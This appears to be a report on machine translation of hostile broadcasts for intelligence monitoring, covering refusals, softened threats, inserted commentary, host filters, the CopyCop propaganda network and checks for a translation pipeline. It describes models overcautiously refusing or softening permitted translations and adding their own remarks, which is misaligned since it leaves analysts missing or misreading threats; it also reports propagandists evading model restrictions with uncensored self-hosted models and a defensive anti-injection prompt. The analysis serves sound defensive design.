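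Random refusals can hide a rare theme for a whole day. If a theme came up five times a day, a model that refused at random as often as PaLM did in the GDELT Project's haircut test, 6 times in 11, would lose all five mentions on about one day in twenty. Had FBIS analysts used such a model in December 1941, the absence of peace appeals they noticed could have been caused by random refusals.

Monitoring services staffed by people also had breaks in their records, such as the gap in FBIS's Persian coverage while a monitor was on leave, and nobody could fill them cheaply. A service that keeps its recordings can now use a new model to retranslate old material. Translating GDELT's whole archive cost less than many analysts earn in a year, so a service that changes models need not leave a long series translated partly by the old model and partly by the new one.

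### False alarms and wasted hours

A remark that a model inserts into a translation can take up an analyst's time because it is surprising. The GDELT Project expects both software and human analysts to flag an apparent Kremlin admission at once. Someone then has to find the recording, have a linguist listen to it, and perhaps tell colleagues who have already read the report that it was wrong.

If 1% of the illustrative service's 10,000 daily items contained such a remark and each took 15 minutes to investigate, the 100 investigations would take 25 hours a day, or the work of about three full-time analysts. At a rate of 0.1%, they would take two and a half hours. This assumes that someone notices every remark. Unnoticed remarks take no time to investigate, but they stay in the files, attributed to the broadcaster.

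Sharpened translations add false alarms of another kind. Suppose the model makes 1% of the 9,500 harmless items sound hostile. That adds 95 false items to the 414 real ones on an ordinary day, for a total of 509, close to the true number of 500. A manager who checked only the daily total would think the system was working well, even though 86 hostile items were missing and nearly a fifth of those counted were mistakes.

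After several dramatic threats turn out to be translation errors, an analyst may also wait for confirmation before acting on the next one. This is sensible if most such alarms are false, but it delays the response when the threat is real.

### Automatic coding of conflict news

Much conflict research relies on event coding, in which programs process news reports and record who did what to whom. Governments and researchers use the records to follow unrest and try to predict violence. Many of these programs work only in English, so someone has to translate reports in other languages first. In 2024, *Keep it Local*, by Osorio, Alsarra and colleagues, tested how much machine translation affects one step of event coding, sorting sentences by type.

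They took 7,800 sentences from United Nations Security Council texts that professional translators had already put into English, Spanish and Arabic. Twelve people with training in politics first marked each sentence as relevant to conflict and cooperation or not. They then sorted the relevant ones into four types:

- Verbal conflict, such as a threat or a demand.
- Material conflict, such as an assault or a sanction.
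- Verbal cooperation, such as an agreement.
- Material cooperation, such as aid or a retreat.

The researchers translated the Spanish and Arabic sentences into English with four systems, of which DeepL, a commercial translation service, did best. They then trained small language models to label sentences as the human coders had, some on DeepL's English and others on the original Spanish or Arabic. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that were right with the share of relevant sentences it found, and have a maximum of 1.

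| Task | Source language | Best score on DeepL's English | Best score on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant or not | Spanish | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| Relevant or not | Arabic | 0.918 | 0.908 |
| Four types | Spanish | 0.631 | 0.641 |
| Four types | Arabic | 0.668 | 0.629 |

Translation did little harm, and in three of the four comparisons the models did slightly better on the translated text. Osorio and colleagues had expected the opposite. The comparison changed the classifier as well as the text, so one possible reason is that the English models were better to begin with.

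Osorio and colleagues still recommend working in the original language, partly because DeepL changed the length of the texts. Its English had 13.8% fewer words than the Spanish and 9.8% more than the Arabic. They suggest that these changes, which they call distortions, artificially improved the scores. But the changes are roughly what a good human translator would produce. In the UN's professional translations, the average sentence has 27 words in English, 31 in Spanish and 24 in Arabic, so the English is about 13% shorter than the Spanish and 12.5% longer than the Arabic.

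They criticize existing datasets more strongly, arguing that ICEWS and POLECAT, two prominent collections of conflict events, either used low-quality machine translation or lack a clear explanation of how their sources were translated. Users who don't know which system produced the English can't judge how much translation errors affect the data.

The experiment is reassuring about formal text and a dedicated translation system, but hostile broadcasts would be a harder test. Security Council documents contain few insults for DeepL to soften, and a general assistant, unlike DeepL, might add remarks. The classifiers were also trained on DeepL's English before being tested on it, so they could adapt to any regular patterns in its translations. They could not adapt in this way if a monitoring service later changed its translation model without retraining them.

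The four types are also very broad. "Our missiles will burn their harbour" and "our missiles could burn their harbour" would probably both count as verbal conflict, so a coding program might code them the same way even though the difference matters greatly to an analyst. An inserted remark could do more damage. If a model added "Only dialogue can protect civilians on both sides" to the Port Varo threat, the program might record an offer of cooperation on the same day as the threat. The experiment couldn't show how often this would happen, because it excluded sentences that belonged to more than one type.

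### Can't analysts read the originals?

An analyst who has the original and knows the language can catch any of these errors. Agencies seem to have planned for such checks. Before the CIA introduced its open-source chatbot, ExecutiveGov reported that the tool would let analysts see the original source of an answer.

But many analysts can't read that source. Christopher Nickols, a former head of British Defence Intelligence, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that BBC Monitoring's language expertise went beyond what the intelligence world had. One reason is that the BBC could hire linguists whose nationality or family ties would have kept them from getting a security clearance. The armed forces are also short of linguists. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, fewer than 500 people in the British forces had professional proficiency in a foreign language in 2016, though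 this figure doesn't include civilian intelligence staff.

Time also limits how much can be checked. In the illustrative service, checking the 414 items that registered as hostile would take more than 100 hours a day at 15 minutes each. These checks would catch threats that the model had exaggerated, but none of the 86 that it had refused or softened, because those would not be among the 414. To find them, someone would have to check items that looked harmless.

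### Are refusals easy to see?

Some refusals are visible to the user. The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT Experiments* describes a warning about a possible breach of OpenAI's content policy that appeared while ChatGPT was summarising a Russian news broadcast. Software can also detect some refusals. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST*, a user reports that Gemini blocked translations and returned a code giving the reason, even though the user had set every adjustable safety filter to block nothing.

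A service that logs these codes could correct much of the error in the illustrative count. Refusals rise from 40 to 200 in the crisis, which is itself a warning. If the service counts refused items as hostile, the hostile total rises from 454 to 920. This 103% increase is very close to the true one. The correction works here because every refused item in the example is hostile. It would work less well with a model that also refused harmless items, such as recipes and haircut stories.

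Refusals are probably the easiest of these errors to manage, because they appear in the log with a code, as long as someone looks at it. Translations that soften the original or leave out a sentence have no such code. A government that buys a model mainly because it refuses less may reduce only the errors it could already see.

### Human services missed things too

Any comparison of language models with human monitors has to include the material the humans never translated. By the end of the Second World War, BBC monitors were translating about a quarter of the words they heard. In 2016 Keir Giles of the research institute Chatham House, a former BBC monitor, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the BBC's monitoring service could no longer monitor the main Russian defence news agency or the Russian defence ministry's television station, Zvezda. A model that refused to translate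 8% of Zvezda's hostile items would still have reported far more of them than the BBC service did.

The kind of item a method misses matters as well as the number. Human monitors usually try to keep the most important items, and would rank a threat from a general staff near the top. A model that refuses hostile text loses some of those items. Human selection wasn't always better, since the BBC sometimes dropped items it considered libellous, but a customer could at least ask an editor why.

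In a 2025 interview quoted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the head of the Israeli Intelligence Corps' language school said the war in Gaza had shown "how wrong it was to believe that technology can replace human beings" in dealing with language. The Israeli military planned to recruit more people for this work. The head of a language school has an obvious interest in seeing more linguists hired, and the quotation doesn't identify a translation that failed. Still, it suggests that the Israeli military thought it had relied too much on technology.

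Even a flawed model adds information about a channel that nobody was translating, provided that readers don't assume that anything missing from its output was never broadcast. Replacing a human monitor who already covers a hostile station with a model is riskier, because the service could miss threats it used to catch and would lose the person most likely to notice the omissions.

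## How should a machine translator handle hostile text, and how can a pipeline check it?

A model translating for a monitoring service should translate a broadcaster's threats and insults faithfully and keep any comment of its own separate from the translation. Translation researchers broadly support this, and at least one large developer's rules allow it. But propagandists also use language models to translate, which gives developers a reason for caution. A model may also fail to follow the rule, so the service needs ways to catch translations that break it.

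### The case for translating everything

*No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Meta's NLLB translation model, argues that a reliable general-purpose system should translate any text adequately, including text that people may regard as toxic, without adding toxicity of its own. The paper counts added toxicity as a catastrophic mistranslation, along with wrong names, genders, numbers and units, and reversals of meaning.

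Their list does not include removed toxicity. In *ReSeTOX*, García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023) call both added and deleted toxicity a significant mistake when a translation is meant to represent its source faithfully, though they think additions do more damage to users' trust. That is probably true for someone who finds an obscenity in a friend's holiday message, but for an analyst a deletion can be worse because it can hide a threat.

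Codes for court interpreters generally have a similar requirement. People in the courtroom understand that the interpreter is relaying someone else's words. If a witness repeats an obscene threat, the interpreter has to keep the obscenity in the translation, because the court can't judge the threat from a polite version.

ReSeTOX, a method for stopping a translation model from adding abuse, shows how a safety measure can damage a translation. When a toxicity detector flags a partly finished translation, the program slightly adjusts the model's attention and reranks the candidate translations. This cut added toxicity by an average of 57% across 164 languages. On a standard test without toxic text, the translations kept about 99.5% of their quality score.

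The loss of quality was greater where the method had to intervene. In six languages, the translations' measured similarity to their sources fell to about 95% of its earlier level. The Catalan translation of "It's hard being a shaggy veteran" had added an obscenity. ReSeTOX removed it but also left out "shaggy".

The English test sentences contained none of the listed abusive terms, so a toxic word in the translation was usually a mistake. Hostile broadcasts, however, often contain insults. A detector that checks only the translation would flag "vermin" whether the translator had rendered it correctly or invented it, so a monitoring service has to look for the insult in the original first.

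### What developers' rules allow

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a model should comply when users ask it to translate, paraphrase, summarise or classify text they have supplied, even if the output would normally be off limits. OpenAI reasons that a transformed copy gives people who already have the text little extra power to do harm, and that many other tools can translate it anyway.

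The argument that the user already has the text is weaker for translation than for spell-checking, because a translation can bring the text new readers. Someone with a militant group's pamphlet in Arabic, for example, could use a translation to recruit Swahili speakers. The argument that other tools are available is stronger, because one company's refusal achieves little if a conventional translation service accepts the same text.

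OpenAI also requires users to supply the text itself, not a link or a title. The model may not invent missing parts of disallowed material, or clarify or correct instructions for causing harm. The ban on filling gaps suits a monitoring service, which would rather have a marked gap than a guess. The ban on corrections could occasionally hinder an analyst. If a broadcast included bomb-making instructions, the model could translate them but could not explain how to fix an error in them.

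The exception covers OpenAI's rules on restricted and sensitive content. The sensitive content rules include those on hate and violent extremism, so the exception seems to cover most hostile broadcasts. However, OpenAI's only example of a translation request is for a German version of an English question about where to buy cannabis.

A model could misapply another of its examples when translating. A user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", and for an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI approves an answer that labels the quotation as propaganda and criticises it, and counts the quotation alone as a violation. This makes sense when the model chooses the quotation, but a model that did the same with a broadcast supplied by an analyst would insert commentary into the translation.

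OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises among the changes but do not mention translation. A monitoring service should therefore check whether newer models insert more corrections into their translations.

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values it wants them to have. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, treats what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or speaking as a character, as an exception to ordinary honesty. Translation is similar, because a model that writes "our missiles will burn their harbour" is reporting a general's words rather than making its own claim. A model that treated translation this way would have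 no honesty-based reason to correct the general's statement.

### The CopyCop network

Developers also have to consider people who translate propaganda to spread it. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes a network of fake news sites, probably run from Russia, that had uploaded more than 19,000 articles by March 2024. Its operators used language models to copy, translate and slant articles from outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper *La Croix*.

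The operators carelessly left some of their instructions and some of the models' replies on the sites. More than 90 articles on one site included a request to rewrite the text with a "conservative stance" against the French government. TNW's *LLMs have become a weapon of information warfare* (2024) quotes a reply that described a translation as "done in a conservative tone, as requested by the user". Another article ended with a model's statement that it was committed to unbiased translation and had "omitted the requested cynical tone and biased context".

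If the original article was not cynical, the model was right to leave the cynicism out, because a faithful translation doesn't add a tone that the source lacks. In that case fidelity and resistance to propaganda required the same thing, and they conflict only when the source itself is cynical. A model trained to remove cynicism from every translation would have thwarted CopyCop, but it would also have distorted a monitor's translation of a cynical Kremlin commentary.

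The model's note was honest, but the model put it in the body of the text, and the site published it as the article's last paragraph. The two replies also show that the operators sometimes got the slant they wanted. Neither Recorded Future nor TNW reports how often a model declined.

*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (Recorded Future, 2025) reports that by September 2025 the operators were very likely running uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom Recorded Future links to the network, had complained in January 2025 about the bias of Western models. The network had set up more than 300 sites since the start of the year and begun publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

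Restrictions on commercial models therefore didn't stop CopyCop. They may have made its work harder, since Recorded Future thinks uncensored models follow instructions less reliably and so leave more telltale remarks in the articles. But the network also left such remarks in 2024, when it was very likely using OpenAI's models.

If a model refuses to translate hostile text, an analyst may miss an important broadcast, while a propagandist can get around the refusal by running a model on their own server. Refusing to add slant doesn't hinder analysts, because they don't ask for it. Developers can also act against accounts. OpenAI mentions blocking particular requests and monitoring for unusual activity, which suits this problem better than judging single texts, because a threat reads the same whether an analyst or a propagandist submits it.

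### Is a separate note enough?

Even an accurate translation can spread propaganda once someone publishes it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has argued that propaganda absorbed and repeated by chatbots is a greater threat than falsehoods people make with AI. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, reports that language models occasionally link directly to material from foreign information operations. English translations of state broadcasts could add to the material chatbots draw on, although neither organisation warns about monitoring services in particular.

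Inside a monitoring service, a marked note can supply the missing context. This works less well in public, because the note can be separated from the text. A journalist may copy one sentence without the note, and a program that gathers training data may keep a page's main text and drop the box beside it. FBIS's telegrams to prisoners' families avoided this problem by putting the warning in the same short message as the prisoner's name.

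A service that publishes its translations could put the attribution into every excerpt without changing the translated words, for example by opening with "State radio reported the General Staff as declaring". The added words would be the service's own and stand outside the quotation. The service could also keep full texts off the open web, but that would restrict access for scholars and journalists who would use them.

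### The old rules as a specification

The human services' editorial rules can become a record with separate fields. In the design below, every translated item has all seven.

| Field | What it contains | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The recording, the original-language text, the station, the time and the intended audience | Nobody overwrites it, and doubtful words stay marked. |
| Text | The translation | It contains no comments or corrections. |
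| Form | "Full text", "excerpt" or "summary" | An excerpt shows where the cuts are. |
| Notes | Explanations of wording, sounds and errors in the source | Each note names the person or model that wrote it. |
| Analysis | Judgements about intentions and likely events | An analyst writes it, and the translator doesn't see it first. |
| Events | Refusals, filter blocks, empty answers and repeated attempts | The software records each one automatically. |
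| Version | The model, its instructions and settings, the date, and links to earlier versions | A correction never silently replaces an earlier text. |

Keeping the source text beside the translation matters most, because every other check depends on it. The software should number the sentences in both languages so that a linguist can find the original of a doubtful phrase in seconds. It should also link each sentence to its place in the recording, because the source text of a broadcast is often a computer transcript with its own errors.

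The version field addresses a fault in the FBIS archive, where readers could find two accounts of NATO's future from one Slovak newspaper with nothing linking them. It also lets an analyst check whether a shift in a station's tone began the day the service changed its model.

The GDELT Project has proposed something similar for the translation itself, with a readable version alongside an annotated one for professionals. The annotations would give alternative translations, connotations, confidence levels, and the places where the system had changed the wording to make it fluent. An analyst could then see that "authorities" had been one option and "lackeys" another. Linguists would need to test the confidence levels by checking, for example, that roughly 900 of a thousand phrases rated at 90% confidence are right.

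Even with separate fields, a model can still write a rebuttal in the text field. A service that chose an uncensored model to avoid refusals might also struggle to get correctly formatted output. CopyCop's operators apparently had trouble getting their models to produce JSON, a common format for data with labelled fields.

### Logging refusals

A separate filter probably blocked PaLM's translations of the haircut story, and other hosts use such filters too. Microsoft describes a filter for hosted models that sorts text into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels, from "safe" to "high". It applies content filters by default to nearly all the OpenAI models it hosts. A service could therefore choose a model that translates threats and still have the host's filter block the translations.

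A translation tool's own instructions can also set off a filter. In *Default prompt flagged with content violation*, a user of the website software Drupal reports that its translation tool failed on Microsoft's service. The tool's standard instructions told the model to ignore any later text meant to trick it. The filter flagged this safeguard as an attack, and the translation worked once the user removed it.

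The log should record whether the model, the host's filter or a technical fault stopped the translation, any category and severity the filter assigned, and the exact instructions given to the model. The analyst should also see an entry for the missing item, such as "Port Varo, state radio, 18:00, not translated, blocked as violence".

Software should log every translation attempt, including the refusals that come before a success. If it only retried until a translation got through, a model that refuses half the time would appear never to refuse, and nobody would notice if the refusal rate rose during a crisis.

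### A model trained on hostile chat

A service can try to reduce errors by training a model on the kind of text it monitors. *Towards Better Understanding of Cybercrime* (2024) describes such an attempt with messages from NoName057(16), a Russian-speaking group that carries out politically motivated cyberattacks. The researchers collected 5,455 messages from its public Telegram channel and used the first 130.

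A native Russian speaker translated all 130 messages into English. The researchers then had eight language models translate 100 of them, and the same expert chose the best version of each. GPT-3.5 did best. The expert corrected its translations and added 25 items of vocabulary, and the researchers trained it further on the resulting 125 examples. They kept the other 30 messages for testing.

Seven native Russian speakers compared the two versions of GPT-3.5 on the test messages without knowing which was which. They preferred the retrained version in 64% of 103 answers. Both versions correctly handled a pun on the name of the news site *Segodnya* ("today"), which Google Translate and DeepL missed. The retrained version translated jargon better, particularly terms it had been trained on.

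This is a good result for so few examples, but a weak test of fidelity. One expert wrote the reference translations, chose the model and corrected its output, so the model may partly have learned that person's taste. The raters chose which translation they preferred and did not score whether insults were as strong as in the original. They also said the two versions were often hard to tell apart. The messages all came from the start of the channel, so the test couldn't show how well the model would translate slang that appeared later.

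Some of the raters felt "irritated" or "triggered" by the work, and fewer than half finished the survey. A monitoring service that relies on linguists to check hostile text should expect them to tire and start missing errors.

OpenAI also cancelled some of the translation and training jobs because its systems had flagged the messages as hate speech. So a service can lose access to a hosted model while training it to handle hostile text. The researchers planned to repeat the work with open models, which they could run themselves.

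Automatic scores were little help in choosing between the two versions. The researchers used three measures that compare a translation with the human reference, and the original model scored slightly higher on two of them. In one message, the original model wrote "attached" where the Russian meant "attacked", yet its translation scored higher than the correct one on all three measures. A score based on matching words counts this error as a single wrong word, even though it removes the attack from the message.

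### Checks, and what gets past them

Some checks need no understanding of the text. Software can confirm that the numbers and web addresses in the translation match those in the source, which would have caught Google Translate altering addresses in the group's messages. It can also flag a translation that has more sentences than the source, or far fewer words. These length checks would usually catch an inserted remark, but they might miss one that replaced an omitted sentence of the same length.

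A pipeline can produce a literal translation alongside the fluent one, to preserve stock phrases and odd images that a fluent version tends to smooth away. An analyst who sees "will not answer for the consequences" next to "issued a stern warning" knows to check which is closer to the original. But if one model writes both versions, it may make the same mistake twice. Readers of a literal version may also mistake a dead idiom for a vivid threat.

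Software can compare the output of two translation systems and send serious disagreements to a linguist, but it will miss errors that both systems make. Suppose each system seriously mistranslates 4% of 500 hostile items a day, or 20 items. If their errors were independent, both would fail on fewer than one item a day on average. If the second system repeated half of the first one's errors, the comparison would miss about ten a day. Models with similar training data or the same parent model are more likely to share mistakes, so the service should choose systems with different origins.

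The software shouldn't settle disagreements by majority vote. If two assistants write "authorities" and a dedicated model writes "lackeys", the vote selects the softer word and discards the only correct translation.

**Error categories.** A service learns more from a linguist who marks each error by type than from a single score. The types should include additions, omissions, statements attributed to the wrong speaker, and changes in force or tone. The linguist should also rate each error by how much it could mislead an analyst. The service can then see, for example, that a new model makes fewer mistakes overall but drops more conditions from threats.

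General scales can hide such errors. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà et al.) uses a five-point scale that puts meaning well ahead of fluency. A translation scores 2 if it loses or changes important information in a way that alters the meaning, and 4 if it differs only in things like style, emphasis or implication. Translating "lackeys" as "authorities" might well earn a 4, so a monitoring service that cares about tone would need to check translations that score 4.

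Three people rate each sentence, and the median is the recorded score. This limits the effect of one eccentric rater, but it also hides a problem that only one rater notices. If two raters give a translation 5 and the third gives it 2 because a condition is missing, the recorded score is 5. For hostile text, a low score from even one rater should trigger a second look.

Some raters are also stricter than others, which matters if a service wants to compare its Russian translations with its Persian ones. Costa-jussà and colleagues had every rater score a shared set of English sentence pairs, on which the average was close to 3. In the simplest of their corrections, the adjusted score is:

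> adjusted score = H − (C − 3)

H is the average score that a group of raters gives a system, and C is the same group's average on the shared set. If strict raters give the system 3.4 and the shared set 2.6, the adjusted score is 3.4 − (2.6 − 3), or 3.8. The correction makes averages fairer, but it can't account for omissions that every rater missed.

In back-translation, a second system translates the English back into the original language, and software compares the result with the source. An analyst who doesn't know the language can use the comparison to decide what to query. The method tends to show missing clauses and changed verbs, but it also raises false alarms, because a good translation rarely comes back in the same words. More seriously, the second system may repair an error. If it was trained on thousands of the station's broadcasts, it might turn a bland English phrase back into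 the usual insult, and the comparison wouldn't show that the English had been softened.

In the invented service that receives 10,000 items a day, the 46 softened threats are among the 9,546 items whose translations look harmless. A linguist who checked 100 of these at random would have only about a 38% chance of finding at least one softened threat.

A targeted sample would contain more of the softened threats. Suppose a program scores the originals for hostility and picks out 200 items that look hostile in the original but harmless in English, including 40 of the 46 softened threats. A random 100 of those 200 would contain about 20 of them. The program would probably miss formal threats without abusive words, so the service still needs a small random sample to estimate how many softened threats the program misses.

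### One threat in the pipeline

Suppose the station that threatens Port Varo broadcasts in Russian, and its announcer reads this sentence:

> Генеральный штаб заявляет: если холуи в Порт-Варо впустят ещё хоть один иностранный военный корабль, наши ракеты сожгут их гавань до самой воды.

The service saves the recording and a computer transcript, then sends the sentence to a general assistant. The host's filter blocks the sentence as violent. The software logs the block, alerts an editor and sends the sentence to a dedicated translation model. The editor also sends it to the assistant through a second host with a less strict filter. Both systems produce an English translation.

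| System | Translation |
|---|---|
| General assistant | The General Staff warns that if the authorities in Port Varo admit one more foreign warship, our missiles could burn their harbour to the waterline. Only dialogue can protect civilians on both sides. |
| Dedicated model | The General Staff declares: if the lackeys in Port Varo let in even one more foreign warship, our missiles will burn their harbour right down to the water. |

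The software finds that the assistant used two English sentences for one Russian sentence, and marks the remark about dialogue as a possible addition. The comparison of the two systems' translations flags "warns", "authorities" and "could". When a third system translates the assistant's version back into Russian, *kholui*, a contemptuous word for servants, becomes *vlasti*, the ordinary word for authorities, and *sozhgut* ("will burn") becomes *mogut szhech* ("can burn" or "could burn").

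Because the item contains a threat of attack, the service doesn't wait for a linguist. It releases the dedicated model's version at once, labelled as an unchecked machine translation. A linguist then listens to the recording, confirms *sozhgut*, and edits the English so that it uses the service's standard terms. The finished record looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The Russian sentence, with a link to the recording. State radio, domestic service, 18:00. |
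| Text | The General Staff declares that if the lackeys in Port Varo admit even one more foreign warship, our missiles will burn their harbour to the waterline. |
| Form | Excerpt: one sentence from a 12-minute bulletin. |
| Notes | *Kholui* is an insult. The Russian for "to the waterline" is literally "to the very water". (Linguist) |
| Analysis | The General Staff is probably trying to keep the warship away and has not yet decided to attack. (Analyst) |
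| Events | One block by the first host's filter, category violence. One assistant translation rejected for softening and an added sentence. |
| Version | Second version. Replaces the unchecked machine translation released at 18:09. |

If both systems had written "authorities", comparing their translations would not have flagged that word, though the back-translation might have. If the transcription software had misheard *sozhgut*, every comparison of the written texts could have shown no discrepancy, and the linguist would have found the mistake only by playing the recording.
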